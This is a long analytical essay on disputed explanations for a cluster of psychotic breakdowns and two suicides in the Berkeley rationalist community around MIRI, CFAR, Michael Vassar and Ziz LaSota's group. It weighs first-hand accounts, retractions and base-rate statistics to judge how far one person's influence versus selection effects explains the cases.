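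But none of this distinguishes MIRI's influence from the wider circle's. Her friends were at least as interested in evil as people at MIRI were, and both believed that one small group must save the world.

### Alexander's explanation and Taylor's replies

Alexander thought Taylor had left out the most important influence. He said she belonged to Vassar's circle, and that the circle tried to "jailbreak" people from ordinary society through tough conversations, breaking down the self and sometimes a lot of psychedelics. He said Vassar had tried this on Taylor, who then tried to form a group opposed to MIRI and CFAR and had a breakdown. He believed Vassar's methods tended to produce both results.

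Alexander thought Taylor's first post partly confirmed this. She had written that psychosis doesn't have to be a bad thing and can be a form of exploration if people are supportive. She cited R. D. Laing, a 1960s psychiatrist who saw madness as a possible source of insight. Alexander said Vassar's circle admired Laing for this view. He considered the view wrong and closely connected with the harm the circle did.

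Taylor answered him point by point in December. She said that she had tried psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, partly because other friends suggested it, and that she didn't regret it. But the trip that began the crisis came after she had been talking with him for months, and she didn't say whether he or his friends encouraged that one. She confirmed that he thought psychedelics could help people see through deception, and said that this had been true for her.

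She added that this opinion was becoming mainstream, thanks to research at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere. The comparison doesn't help her case much, because researchers select their participants and watch over them during the session, whereas Taylor went to a family gathering the next day without having slept.

Her reply about distrust is stronger. She says she already felt that people around her were harming her or MIRI's mission before she discussed it with Vassar, and that talking with him and others was a relief. She also found his outlook less frightening than the pessimism about AI companies she had heard from MIRI's leaders. Vassar thought people in institutions were too busy undermining each other to coordinate well enough to cause a catastrophe, and he encouraged her to reason with people who seemed destructive. A commenter pointed out that people could destroy the world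 by accident, without coordinating to destroy it. That is a good argument against Vassar's theory, but the theory could still comfort someone who believed it.

Conversations that brought relief could still have done harm. A person who suspects her employer may feel much better when a clever friend says she is right, but end up more suspicious of everyone. By October, Taylor was extremely paranoid about her friends as well as MIRI. Her testimony is good evidence that Vassar didn't start the suspicion, but it can't show whether he made it worse.

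Alexander had also accused the circle of treating borderline psychosis as a success. In response, Taylor relied on a message that Vassar sent to Davis on 9 October 2017. Vassar asked Davis to come by so that he could learn how similar Davis's earlier breakdown had been to Taylor's, and wrote, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." A critic of her post objected that one message proves little. But Vassar wrote it at the time of the breakdown and had no obvious reason to pretend to a friend, so it is good evidence that he didn't welcome what had happened to her. It also shows that he had noticed a pattern by then, which counts against treating her case as an isolated misfortune.

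The message doesn't cover milder states. Taylor conceded that Vassar thinks people who are slightly closer to psychosis than average, such as some relatives of people with schizophrenia, may be more productive intellectually. She noted that Alexander himself has cited research linking schizophrenia in a family to verbal ability in the relatives. But someone can believe such people have strengths without thinking anyone should try to become more like them. Taylor later edited her post to clarify that Alexander and Vassar disagree about the trade-offs. Another commenter who knew Vassar said he had never seen Vassar suggest pushing people toward such a state.

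The charge about discouraging treatment fits Taylor's story least well. Vassar's friends called an ambulance within the week and eventually decided, in communication with him, that she needed to be in a psychiatric hospital. She believed he was in the chat where they decided this, but wasn't certain. She said a week of care at home was at most a mild form of discouraging treatment, and often a sensible thing to try.

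Still, a week is a long time for someone who is hallucinating and can't sleep, and a general dislike of psychiatry might help explain the delay. In the October discussion, one participant remembered many people around Vassar bringing up, apparently unprompted, how bad involuntary commitment was. This person thought the circle had already damaged its members' relationship with psychiatrists by the time one of them became psychotic. Taylor was afraid that others would commit her, and says nobody asked whether she wanted to go.

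The medication also counts against Vassar, though not in the way Alexander meant. Taylor says that he might have foreseen the bad effect if he had thought more carefully, but she considered the drug a reasonable guess because it reduces anxiety. A commenter pointed out that, in the middle of a long post defending Vassar, she had reported that he directly made her worse. The mistake shows poor judgment about a very sick person, and it is a reason to call a doctor sooner. But it can't explain how she became ill, because she was already psychotic by then.

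One of Vassar's defenders thought that outsiders were judging him unfairly. He wrote that most people avoid anyone who seems close to a breakdown, because they will be blamed if it goes badly and get little credit if it goes well. He said he had seen Vassar help in a fair number of similar situations that turned out all right and that nobody heard about. If so, Vassar would be linked to more breakdowns than he caused.

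Taylor guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had. She also listed more than 20 people relevant to it, from her closest friends to Jung, the Buddha and Jesus. Vassar looks like a minor figure on the list partly because it counts a writer who died centuries ago alongside a man she talked with regularly. Several of the friends listed had met each other through Vassar. Taylor argued that he could hardly have arranged her breakdown when he had so little direct contact with her at the time. But Alexander hadn't accused him of arranging anything, and had said he didn't think Vassar caused psychosis on purpose.

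Taylor explained in the comments why readers might discount some of this. Vassar was her friend, and she had "a political motive" for not letting people single him out, which probably made her write more like a lawyer. Friends had also helped with the text. A co-writer supplied the one-paragraph overview near the top of *Occupational Infohazards*, which contains some of its strongest claims, including those about coercion and fear for her life. Taylor said she couldn't have written that paragraph herself but included it because on reflection it seemed true.

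Alexander's reply to the December post was much closer to Taylor's position than his original comment. He had been looking into the matter, and said he generally agreed with her facts about Vassar, though not with many of her interpretations. He now thought that Vassar's ideas and psychedelics "may have contributed" to her problems but weren't the only cause. Taylor had never claimed that Vassar played no part. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mainly about how large a part he had played.

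### The quarrel over "auras" and "demons"

They argued more bitterly about whether Taylor had shown signs of psychosis while she still worked at MIRI. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she says she thought at the time that people might have "auras" in a sense at least as rigorous as the one in which they have charisma, and was afraid that people would call her crazy for saying so. She also says that she believed she had demonic powers after she fell ill, and discusses other people's fears that somebody had planted a demon in their minds.

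Alexander combined these passages and took her to be complaining that MIRI hadn't taken her seriously when she talked about demons and auras while "borderline psychotic." He guessed from what she wrote that MIRI had told her to get medical help, and thought it had been right to do so. He added that such thinking was so rarely useful that "treating it as a psychiatric emergency is warranted."

Taylor took "it" to mean the talk about auras and demons. If so, a psychiatrist was saying that people could be locked up for using words that many Christians and New Age believers use every day, which she called a restriction on free speech. Hoffman then quoted every mention of demons or auras in her first post. Only the remark about auras and charisma described something she had said or thought while at MIRI. He agreed with that remark, and asked whether he was having a psychiatric emergency too.

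Alexander replied that he had meant psychosis was the emergency. Otherwise, he joked, "we'd have to commit half of Berkeley." His original sentence was ambiguous, and Taylor had understandably misread it. She marked the correction in her post and withdrew the argument that depended on her reading.

Alexander's own mistake was about dates. Taylor agreed that she had needed treatment in October, but said she had not needed it between January and June, when she was at MIRI. She doubted that a psychiatrist would have diagnosed her with psychosis then, though she couldn't prove it. Alexander accepted that on this account there had been no emergency at MIRI, apologized in case he had confused the two periods, and edited his comment. Taylor's account rules out the idea that MIRI noticed a developing psychosis and responded well, and it also makes it hard to blame MIRI for failing to notice one.

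The friend who had found Taylor wandering thought that she and Alexander were arguing about the wrong symptom. Her speech had stayed fairly coherent for most of the episode, but he was alarmed by how fast she lost the ability to look after herself. He suspected that the argument over strange language was "politically convenient" for both, because Alexander wanted to discredit mystical ideas and Taylor wanted to show that MIRI's ideas had driven her crazy. Another friend, who had already been worried about Taylor's lack of sleep, didn't remember her talking about demons or auras.

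Taylor wanted people to discuss ideas like demons and auras openly and test them. She had never said demons were real, and she didn't want MIRI to pretend they were. One could check, for instance, whether people who claim to see auras agree with one another more or less than people who rate charisma do. She thought her fear of seeming crazy, and of what others might then do to her, made her condition worse, and that being able to talk this way would have made her less afraid. This is plausible, but a patient discussion of auras might also have strengthened beliefs that were about to become delusions. Nobody tried it, so her case can't show which would have happened.

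She also saw an inconsistency in Alexander's position. If one person can hardly affect another's mind through conversation, Vassar can't have talked people into psychosis. But if conversation can have that strong an effect, the phenomenon is important and poorly understood, and it is odd to scold people for trying to describe it with words like "aura". Alexander admitted that he was being somewhat inconsistent, but preferred this to forcing his views into a neat theory too soon. A commenter suggested that both views could be partly right if a very few people can harm others in this way and nearly everyone else can't. That would make it reasonable to worry about Vassar in particular only if he is one of those few, which her illness alone can't establish.

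### Bloomberg's retelling

In March 2023 Bloomberg told Taylor's story to a much larger audience. Its article, mainly about sexual misconduct and abuse in the same circles, introduced her as a MIRI employee whose job sometimes involved imagining AI torture. It quoted her beliefs that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and reported that she blamed these beliefs partly on the way her work had blurred nightmare and reality. It also mentioned that she had taken psychedelics, "for therapeutic reasons."

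Bloomberg's passage about Taylor doesn't mention that she had left MIRI months earlier, that she had gone three nights without sleep, or that Alexander had offered an alternative explanation and she had answered it. Readers would probably assume she broke down while working as a researcher. Bloomberg also said she spent three weeks in the hospital, but Taylor had written that she spent one to two weeks there and then two in a halfway house. It presented the torture scenarios as part of her duties, although she had softened that claim after critics questioned it in 2021.

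Readers in the community mostly had other complaints. One said that the article gave no dates for most of the incidents, which made old events seem ongoing. He believed that no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade. He may have been right about people working there at the time, but Taylor's own breakdown had happened less than six years earlier, and she had heard of two more among former employees between 2017 and 2021. Another reader objected to the suggestion that the community would respond to such stories with denial, and said that people had taken Taylor's post seriously, though it was controversial.

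## Whether one person's influence explains the other breakdowns

Taylor's breakdown had too many possible causes to separate by studying her case alone, but other cases might help. The outside-influence explanation would have strong support if most of the people who fell ill had spent time with Vassar and similar people who never met him stayed well. But people disagree about how many fell ill and how many of those knew Vassar, and nobody has counted the people who knew him and stayed well.

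### Counting the cases

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor reported at least three psychiatric hospitalizations besides her own in the two organizations' immediate circle. At least one of those people had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it more briefly. She also described a man who became very paranoid and went to jail after an episode. He had never worked for either organization but had attended several CFAR events, including a fairly exclusive one about AI. Including Taylor, these cases involved at least five people.

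One commenter, who had spent a few hours looking into each of three cases, thought all three people had recently spent a lot of time with Vassar, in some cases after taking psychedelics. The commenter recalled that the man who went to jail had also dealt with Vassar shortly before his episode, but accepted that a fifth person had not. The commenter thought four out of five "sure seems pretty high".

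In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor mentioned at least two other former MIRI employees who had become psychotic in the past few years but had not talked much with Vassar or LaSota. PhoenixFriend claimed to know of at least four cases in which Vassar's ideas had played no part. Tyre knew of no cases among CFAR's staff. Both could be right if the people PhoenixFriend had in mind worked elsewhere or hid their illness from colleagues. But another participant pointed out that nobody else had confirmed PhoenixFriend's cases.

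Taylor thought PhoenixFriend's comment showed that her own list was skewed. She knew about cases through her friends, many of whom talked with Vassar, so she was more likely to hear of a breakdown if the person knew him. This is a good point even if PhoenixFriend was wrong about the four cases, because the figure of four out of five came largely from a list compiled by one of Vassar's friends.

The proportion also depends heavily on which reports are true and how much they overlap. If one of the two former employees Taylor reported was the fifth case and the other was new, it falls to four out of six. If Taylor's two cases and PhoenixFriend's four were all additional people, it falls to four out of eleven, which would mean that most of those who broke down had little to do with Vassar.

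Even four out of five means little unless we know what share of the circle knew Vassar. He had once run MIRI and talked with many people. If half the circle had spent time with him, a random group of five would include at least four such people about 19% of the time. If only 25 people out of 300 had, the chance would be less than one in 4,000. The share depends partly on how much contact counts as knowing him, since far more people must have met him at a party than worked with him for months.

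### How Alexander changed his mind

In October 2021, Alexander estimated that most or all of the cases were connected with Vassar. He included anyone involved with LaSota because he thought her group had split off from Vassar's, though he acknowledged that both groups would probably deny this. LaSota had talked with Vassar but also had her own theories, so a breakdown among her friends is weak evidence about Vassar's influence unless something he taught her contributed to it.

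In the same discussion, he offered a weaker version of the charge in a reply to Zack Davis. He said the "minimum viable narrative" was that Vassar was very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then suggested they take drugs. Spotting such people is a selection effect, which Davis had proposed in Vassar's defense. In this version, Vassar is at fault only for suggesting drugs, which doesn't require unusual powers.

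Alexander thought Vassar might also make people doubt every institution and everyone they had considered a friend. He was embarrassed to be upset about something that looked from the outside like "having a nice interesting conversation", but said that these conversations ended in breakdowns at a very high rate. He didn't say how many conversations he was counting, and he had already mentioned that many smart people worked with Vassar without becoming psychotic.

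After talking to Vassar, Alexander updated his comment. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in the same broad part of the rationalist community. That part included many trans women, many mathematically minded people, and some people Vassar had influenced, although Vassar might not have been a central member. They were still trying to work out who had fallen ill first and how the problems had spread. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others passed along. Vassar denied this and promised a fuller explanation.

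The update already made a much weaker claim than the original comment, which described a man who tried to "jailbreak" people and convinced them to take drugs. In the update, his ideas may have reached some of them secondhand. It also didn't explain what "related" meant. Friends can fall ill around the same time because one of them influences the others, but also because they share drugs, lose sleep looking after each other, or hear the same alarming forecast about AI.

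In 2024 Alexander went much further and wrote that he had found no direct causal link between Vassar and the breakdowns. Some people had broken down before they met Vassar. Some had known him so long that meeting him didn't seem to be the trigger, and others had broken down after obvious events in their lives. Alexander now thought the causation mostly ran the other way, because fragile people who were interested in psychedelics joined Vassar's group or were targets for its recruitment. He still believed there was "a little minor direct causation in a few cases".

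Alexander's change of mind is probably the most important evidence about Vassar's role. He was the best-known advocate of the outside-influence explanation, had a professional understanding of psychosis, and had spent time investigating. He had an obvious reason to stand by his original view, but he ended up close to the selection explanation. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion said that Alexander had also apologized to Vassar and Taylor. A writer who had mentioned Vassar's circle in a post agreed to remove the mention after reading the 2024 statement.

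But Alexander didn't publish the case histories, presumably because they were private, so readers have to trust his judgment now as they did in 2021. In the later discussion, someone asked for a public account of what evidence had changed his mind and which criticisms he still stood by. His 2021 comment also reached many more people, and people were still repeating it years later.

### What the people who fell ill say

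Davis thought one of the cases people had in mind was probably his own, from February 2017, and said that Vassar "had nothing to do with causing" it. Vassar visited him in the psychiatric ward, and Davis found the visit incredibly helpful and thought it might have kept him from getting much worse. Davis also took back an earlier claim that Vassar had broken him out of the hospital, which had actually discharged him normally. He explained that he had been crazy at the time and had credited Vassar with abilities Vassar didn't have.

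Alexander disagreed that joining Vassar's circle had done Davis no harm. He hadn't been around for the episode in February, but said emails the two exchanged in April made him suspicious. When Davis had milder problems in 2019, Alexander, without telling him, wrote to Vassar's friends and asked them to leave Davis alone until he felt better. By Alexander's account, they replied that it was correct to be upset on learning that one's whole society was corrupt.

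Alexander's evidence is about how Vassar's friends treated someone who was already struggling. If he remembers the reply accurately, it was bad, but the evidence does little to explain what started the illness in February. Davis says he talked with Vassar a lot between 2017 and 2020, so most of their contact must have come after the episode. That supports his claim, though he doesn't say how much they had talked in the weeks beforehand.

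A second person who had become psychotic blamed casual drug use, and said that Vassar had encouraged her to take fewer drugs. This contradicts the simplest version of the charge. But Vassar's advice about drugs seems to have varied. Davis says that Vassar occasionally recommended cannabis and psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, to him, and that he always refused because of his history of psychiatric problems. He doesn't say when this happened. If it was after Vassar visited him in the hospital, Vassar certainly knew about that history, and recommending psychedelics to him was reckless, even though Davis came to no harm from it.

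Some claims about drugs also grew as people repeated them. In *The Speed of Rumor* (2022), the writer describes telling someone that Vassar had encouraged the writer to take psychedelics, but at ordinary doses. The other person then recalled that one of the people who became psychotic had reported taking high doses, but hadn't said Vassar encouraged it. Two true statements about different people had apparently merged into a more damaging one. The writer was glad the other person accepted the correction, but was "spooked" by how easily the mistake had happened.

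In Taylor's summary of his account, the man who went to jail had been fixated on Vassar but had spoken with him very little, and knew his ideas mainly through other people. The man wrote that several things triggered the episode, including severe physical and mental stress and exposure to powerful ideas. He later added that it is inherently stressful to conclude that humanity is heading for an apocalypse that will kill everyone you care about. During the episode, he tried to steady himself by letting his mental picture of Vassar take over much of his thinking, and then got much worse.

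While he was ill, he also believed that someone associated with Vassar had given him LSD. He no longer believes this, though he can't entirely rule it out. Two people asked around after the incident, one of them looking for anything that could help his legal defense, and found no evidence of drugs. One of them had heard that he was seeking psychiatric care that day and that several people, inside and outside the community, failed to get it for him. If so, his case doesn't fit the claim that Vassar's circle taught people to avoid treatment.

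One critic of the charge against Vassar took the man's account to mean that he had invented a Vassar in his head, on very little evidence, to drive himself crazy. The man agreed that he had built his picture of Vassar from limited information, but he thought it reflected something real, Vassar's deep commitment to challenging people's view of ordinary reality. He didn't directly blame Vassar, who could hardly have foreseen the result, but he hoped Vassar would be more careful.

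Vassar's reputation may have done more harm to the man who fell ill in 2017 than anything Vassar said to him. Taylor wrote that during an enjoyable drug trip earlier that year, she had the thought that Vassar was God, and that she mentioned it to a couple of people. Someone asked whether the idea might have reached the man. Taylor didn't know but guessed that it hadn't, though she said that she and the man had some acquaintances in common and that several people then considered Vassar especially insightful. In a group that talks about a person this way, someone who is losing touch with reality could easily build delusions around him.

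None of these people is a neutral witness to the cause of their own illness. Davis is Vassar's friend, and people who have been psychotic may have gaps in their memory of the crucial weeks. But they know whom they talked to and what drugs they took, while Alexander reasoned about most of these episodes from a distance. Their first-hand accounts make it hard to believe that Vassar was the main cause in every case, or that conversations with him were enough on their own to cause a breakdown.

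### How selection can look like harm

Suppose the wider circle has 300 people. Thirty of them each have a 10% chance of a psychotic episode over some period, and the other 270 each have a 0.5% chance. Suppose also that Vassar knows 25 people in the circle, that 20 of them are at high risk because he likes unusual minds, and that he has no effect on anyone's risk. On average, about two of his 25 contacts, or 8%, will have an episode. Ten of the 275 people he doesn't know are at high risk, and about 2.3 of the 275, or 0.8%, will have an episode. His contacts will have episodes almost ten times as often as everyone else and account for nearly half of all the cases.

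Now suppose he doubles the risk for his high-risk contacts. About four of them will fall ill on average. But even if he were harmless, four or more would fall ill by chance about one time in seven. So a handful of cases can't show whether someone is dangerous or merely has high-risk friends. A better test would compare high-risk people who knew him with high-risk people who didn't, and check whether the trouble began before or after they met him. Alexander seems to have checked the timing, and his findings favored selection.

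One commenter's account also gives some direct evidence of selection, because the commenter's unusual mental states came before the interest in Vassar's circle and led to it. The commenter described introspecting intensely for a period in 2020, without drugs, and entering strange and sometimes disruptive mental states. The commenter already knew Vassar but had been out of touch with him, and began reading Vassar, Hoffman and Taylor closely only after noticing that they were writing about similar experiences.

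Davis's own argument for selection is weaker than it sounds. He relied on Vassar's remark that he sought out people high in Eysenck's psychoticism, but that trait predicts psychosis poorly. The questionnaire for it mostly measures impulsiveness, hostility and disregard for convention, so friends chosen strictly by Eysenck's scale wouldn't necessarily be much more likely to become psychotic. Vassar may have used the word loosely, though, for people who seemed to him close to madness.

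Vassar's willingness to help people in crisis would have a similar effect. A comment in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* points out that helping someone through a mental break is hard even for professionals. Someone who keeps trying will be present at many bad outcomes, even if they didn't cause them.

Working at MIRI could itself have led some people to Vassar. Taylor says she listened to him more because she was working there and his criticisms matched what she saw. If unhappy employees seek out their employer's best-known critic and some later fall ill, he will appear to be the cause even if the job was. A commenter who was otherwise skeptical of Taylor's account agreed that a simple statistical comparison could lead people to mistake a consequence for a cause in this way. So even a strong link between contact with Vassar and breakdowns wouldn't rule out the institutional explanation.

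Taylor also wrote that most or all of the people who fell ill had talked a lot with others such as Salamon, had read and admired Yudkowsky, and had read Alexander's fiction about hell. She thought each of these influences was about as plausible a contributor as Vassar. But nearly everyone in the circle had read Yudkowsky, including the large majority who stayed well. An influence that everyone shares could raise the number of breakdowns in the whole group, but it can't explain why one member fell ill and another didn't. Contact with Vassar could explain that difference if it was much less common.

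### How many cases to expect

It is unclear whether the circle had an unusual number of breakdowns. Taylor tried to estimate this for MIRI by assuming that the lifetime risk of a psychotic break is about 3%. She reasoned that three cases among former employees would match the general population's rate only if MIRI had employed 100 people. She acknowledged that the number of cases was small and that the 3% might be wrong.

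Her calculation makes MIRI look better than it should, because it compares lifetime risk with cases from only a few years. Gregory Simon and colleagues (2017) reviewed American health records and estimated that about 86 in 100,000 people aged 15 to 29 have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, a group would need about 700 people to expect three cases in five years, far more than MIRI ever employed. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) combined studies from many countries and found a lower rate of about 27 in 100,000 a year for psychotic disorders, which would make three cases even more surprising.

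The expected number of cases over three years depends heavily on the size of the group. The group of 50 employees is illustrative, and 1,800 is roughly the number of people who had attended CFAR's longer workshops.

| Group counted | People | Expected cases at 27 per 100,000 a year | Expected cases at 86 per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | 50 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Employees, friends and regular volunteers | 300 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
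| Everyone who attended a longer workshop | 1,800 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

Five cases would be at least six times the number expected among 300 people, but about the number expected among 1,800 at the higher rate. Taylor's five came from the "immediate" social circle, which suggests that the smaller group is closer to the right comparison. But any large population contains a few clusters by chance, and people noticed these breakdowns before deciding which group to count. If the breakdowns had happened among the staff of a Berkeley startup and their friends, someone would have counted that group instead.

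The general population may also be the wrong comparison. A commenter pointed out that autism, ADHD and other conditions seemed unusually common among rationalists, that MIRI presumably hadn't caused those, and that people with one psychiatric condition are more likely to have others. If so, more psychoses would be expected in this group even without any influence from MIRI or Vassar, though nobody has measured how many more. Taylor replied that she was mainly describing how her own psychosis had happened, rather than claiming that MIRI was especially likely to cause psychosis.

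If Vassar had 25 close contacts in the circle, the higher rate would produce about 0.06 cases among them in three years. With 150 contacts, it would produce only about 0.4. So if four of the people who fell ill really were close to him, chance alone probably doesn't explain their illnesses. Either his contacts were already at much higher risk than most people, or something about the circle made them ill, or both.

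### Whether conversation can cause psychosis

The inconsistency Taylor saw in Alexander's view of mental influence also affected how people judged Leverage. Some people at Leverage had feared that others were planting harmful "mental objects" in their minds, and rationalists in the October discussion congratulated themselves on not being so crazy. Yet many of these rationalists believed that Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them. Taylor argued that if Vassar could do this, Leverage's fears became more plausible, and if he couldn't, the rationalists were scapegoating him.

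She thought the charge was especially implausible for the man who went to jail, because Vassar would have had to influence him through someone else, and people closer to the man should have affected him more.

Alexander normally trusted people to judge arguments for themselves, but he thought everyone had to allow exceptions to explain why people stay in cults or emotionally abusive relationships. He claimed only that Vassar's circle involved some of the same poorly understood forces, probably with help from drugs. He allowed that the cause might turn out to be a virus caught at one of the circle's meetings, but he thought it would be wrong to ignore the association between the circle and the breakdowns until the cause was known.

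Taylor responded to the suggestion that only a very few people can do serious harm this way by saying that there must be some reason why those people are different, and that the reason was worth investigating. She also thought some people at Leverage might be equally exceptional. They had learned from unusually skilled bodyworkers, and in sessions with former members she had felt strange mental effects that she had never felt with Vassar.

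Taylor is right that people can't dismiss mental influence at Leverage and then treat it as obvious in Vassar's case. But her dilemma works only if influence is either negligible or mysterious. Someone can do a lot of harm through ordinary conversation, by persuading a friend to take a drug, convincing her that psychiatrists are dangerous, or making her so suspicious of other people that she stops asking them for help. Alexander's accusation included all of these, and none of them requires mental objects. Understood this way, though, the accusation no longer distinguishes Vassar from several other people in the story, who also recommended psychedelics or said frightening things.

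One commenter who had talked with Vassar proposed a more specific mechanism. Many people in the circle thought of themselves as good because they worked on AI alignment or effective altruism. Vassar argued very persuasively that much of this work was not what people claimed it was. Someone who believed him might go from thinking "I'm a good person doing important work" to thinking "I'm an evil person", a phrase the commenter had seen in several accounts of these breakdowns. If this is right, people who had built their identity around MIRI's mission should have been the most vulnerable to his arguments.

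Under this theory, MIRI and Vassar are jointly responsible, because MIRI's mission made people feel that more was at stake while Vassar's criticism took away their comfort. It would also explain why most of Vassar's friends and most of MIRI's employees were fine. But nobody has tested it, and it doesn't fit Taylor particularly well, because she says she felt guilty about disagreeing with MIRI and found Vassar's criticism a relief.

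Other participants worried less about Vassar's arguments than about the distrust that came with them. One said he had helped people and made difficult things clearer, but saw a "poison" of cynicism and paranoia in how his circle talked about institutions. Another thought he encouraged people to see many more of their interactions as conflicts, and pointed out that people who stop assuming those around them mean well may suffer for it, even if their suspicions are correct.

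### The accusation of April 2026

*Evil is bad, actually* restated the outside-influence explanation after Alexander had largely abandoned it. The pseudonymous author accuses Vassar and a second person of psychologically pressuring people until they break down, and says that Vassar attracts people by being interesting, then threatens and destabilizes those who challenge him. The post blames the two for several breakdowns in the author's network, including the author's psychosis years earlier, at least two other psychoses, and two cases in which a previously stable person became "profoundly unhinged but not actually psychotic".

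The author's own experience is the most useful part. In 2017 the author noticed that the people around Vassar seemed "weirdly hollowed out" and tried to talk to him about it, but he refused. When the author raised the alarm with others, a senior member of the community warned that things tended to go wrong for people who opposed Vassar. The author's life then became increasingly strange and stressful, and the breakdown followed. But the author also believes that someone had secretly given them LSD before the breakdown, and doesn't say it was Vassar. If the author was drugged, the LSD could explain the breakdown at least as well as the pressure does.

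A friend's recent crisis prompted the post. The author blamed Vassar for it but admitted to having no "ground truth" about what had happened. The friend later got in touch and was apparently doing better.

One reader asked what Vassar's threats and attempts to destabilize people had looked like. Another asked how many of the harms the author attributed to Vassar and how many to the second person, which matters because the post counts them together. A third asked why the author relied on fragments of other people's stories instead of describing their own dealings with Vassar more fully. Someone answered that bad experiences from five people suggest a pattern, while one person's might only mean that two people didn't get along.

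That answer is reasonable if the five reports are independent. Another commenter recommended listing every incident, estimating how strongly each one counted for or against the accused, and multiplying the estimates. This also assumes independence, but people in this network had been hearing stories about Vassar from each other for nearly a decade. Someone who already believes that he drives people mad will interpret an unpleasant evening with him as further evidence of it. Multiplying the estimates from ten such reports could produce near certainty from what was originally one rumor.

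The post also warns that many of its sources "ended up looking kinda insane", and says this is no coincidence because the pressure is meant to discredit them. Abusers do sometimes discredit their victims this way. But the argument turns a witness's confusion into evidence against Vassar, so a witness's unreliability could never count in his favor. One reader suggested that he might just be conspiratorial and attract similar people, who are easily pushed into a meltdown. Another said that he is known for seeking out people already in crisis, and that it would be better to ask what he does and whether it is appropriate for someone in that state.

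One reader who had lived in Berkeley since 2022 said they had never encountered the kind of psychological pressure the post described. Another had met Vassar at a party in 2025 and found him neither very insightful nor manipulative, but acknowledged that he had been drinking and hadn't wanted anything from them. A commenter who agreed with the post replied that Vassar and his friends choose their targets carefully and avoid people with strong boundaries. That may be true, but it makes the accusation harder to test, because anyone unharmed can be counted as someone they didn't choose. Vassar doesn't appear to have answered the post.

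A commenter who had lived with the second person for a few months in 2024 found it somewhat destabilizing and thought people should know that. But the commenter said it hadn't helped that everyone, including the woman herself, described her as a dangerous cult leader who could distort reality. Once the commenter believed this, even silly jokes could get stuck in their head and drive them crazy. The commenter preferred to call her abrasive, which was also true and much less frightening.

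## The group around Ziz LaSota

Alexander blamed the breakdowns on outside influence from Vassar's circle and from LaSota's group, which he considered an offshoot of that circle. Taylor replied that readers were scapegoating both. Prosecutors have since charged several people associated with LaSota's group with murder, and it can be hard to set those charges aside when reading the 2021 posts.

### The break with CFAR

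In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor describes a subgroup centered on LaSota that left the community around CFAR because its members thought the community was corrupt. Taylor had reached a similar conclusion. She tried to raise her concerns with CFAR, and when that failed, she tried to form her own breakaway group. In 2021 she still thought she had been right about CFAR but regretted many of the actions that followed.

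People outside LaSota's group shared her complaint, and those who held it went on to do very different things. Taylor wrote long posts and argued with her former boss in the comments.

According to Taylor's *Occupational Infohazards*, leading members of the community had also encouraged LaSota to seriously consider that she was probably "net negative", meaning that her involvement would make the future worse. One reason was that she was willing to reveal information they thought would do harm. Taylor only summarizes what the leaders said, and they may have put it more gently. But LaSota lived among people who thought the future might contain an astronomical number of lives, so even a gentle version would have been alarming.

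### What the group believed

Members tried to be "good", by which they meant working for the benefit of all sentient life without favoring those close or similar to them. They were typically vegan, partly to show that people could live this way. They contrasted a good person with a selfish agent who cooperates only with others who make decisions by a similar method, an idea they took from the decision theory Yudkowsky developed.

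The group also had a theory about threats, which Ozy Brennan describes in Asterisk as an obscure version of decision theory on which "you should always escalate when threatened". The theory starts from a sensible idea. Suppose a man demands $100 and threatens a fight that would cost you $1,000. If you are known for paying, everyone like him will try it, but if you are known for always fighting, most of them will leave you alone. Always fighting is cheaper as long as fewer than one in ten would threaten you anyway.

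But the policy doesn't deter anyone who doesn't know its follower's reputation or can't back down. A deputy enforcing an eviction probably doesn't know the tenant's views on decision theory, and if the tenant fights him, the county will send more deputies. Someone who follows the policy with the police will therefore suffer the full consequences of fighting nearly every time and deter almost nobody.

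Taylor writes that the group thought each brain contained two people, one in each half, because most of its structures come in pairs. They thought that one half could sleep while the other stayed awake, and that this would help them tell the two people apart. Dolphins and some birds do sleep with half the brain at a time. Researchers have found that one half of a human brain may sleep slightly more lightly in an unfamiliar place. They have not found that people can keep one half awake at will, and trying to do so would probably disrupt sleep.

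Taylor saw the same danger in these experiments as in her own case, and Brennan also thinks they probably made members worse at reasoning. If so, the experiments could have made members ill without any involvement from Vassar or MIRI.

Taylor says LaSota and her friends were trying to "jailbreak" themselves and each other, so that they would act more on their deepest values and less on social conditioning. Alexander had used the same word for what Vassar's circle did to people, but according to Taylor, Vassar seldom used it. The two circles may have shared some vocabulary because they shared acquaintances, or Alexander may have mixed them up and credited Vassar with an idea more typical of LaSota.

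### Two suicides and the charge of a cover-up

In October 2021 Taylor mentioned two people who had died by suicide. Both had posted on LessWrong for years, and she associated both deaths with LaSota's group, with scrupulosity and with attempts at mental self-improvement.

LaSota told Taylor about the first death in 2018 or 2019, after making her promise to keep the account secret. As Taylor remembers it, the person had been experimenting with half-brain sleep and concluded that one half of their brain was good, in the group's sense, and the other selfish. The two halves apparently came into conflict before the death. LaSota treated the theory of the halves as an infohazard, although she later explained it on her blog.

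Taylor soon told a friend, felt she had done wrong, and asked the friend not to repeat it. She did not see the matter differently until the week she was writing her December post, when she realized that the word "infohazard" had kept people from learning how someone came to die. She writes that she "screamed in horror" at this.

Taylor added a correction to one part of her post after a commenter noted that the person had been in Poland at the time, not with LaSota. The correction makes it less likely that anyone in the group was directing the person face to face, but it doesn't rule out influence, since people can exchange theories and encouragement online.

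The second death was in 2020, and Taylor learned of it only months later. The person who died had labeled the contents of a recent blog post an infohazard, and the post had since disappeared from their website. Someone announced the death on LessWrong but wrote almost nothing about the person's state of mind and didn't link to the blog post. Taylor linked to it in October. The only response she noticed was an indirect one, from someone who wanted to make clear that no central figure at MIRI had invented Roko's basilisk. She thought the responder was asking whether MIRI could be blamed and should have been asking why someone had died.

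She concluded that people had made "distributed attempts" to cover up the causes of the two deaths. She took the lack of discussion as strong evidence of this, reasoning that a dramatic and mysterious death ordinarily attracts a lot of interest.

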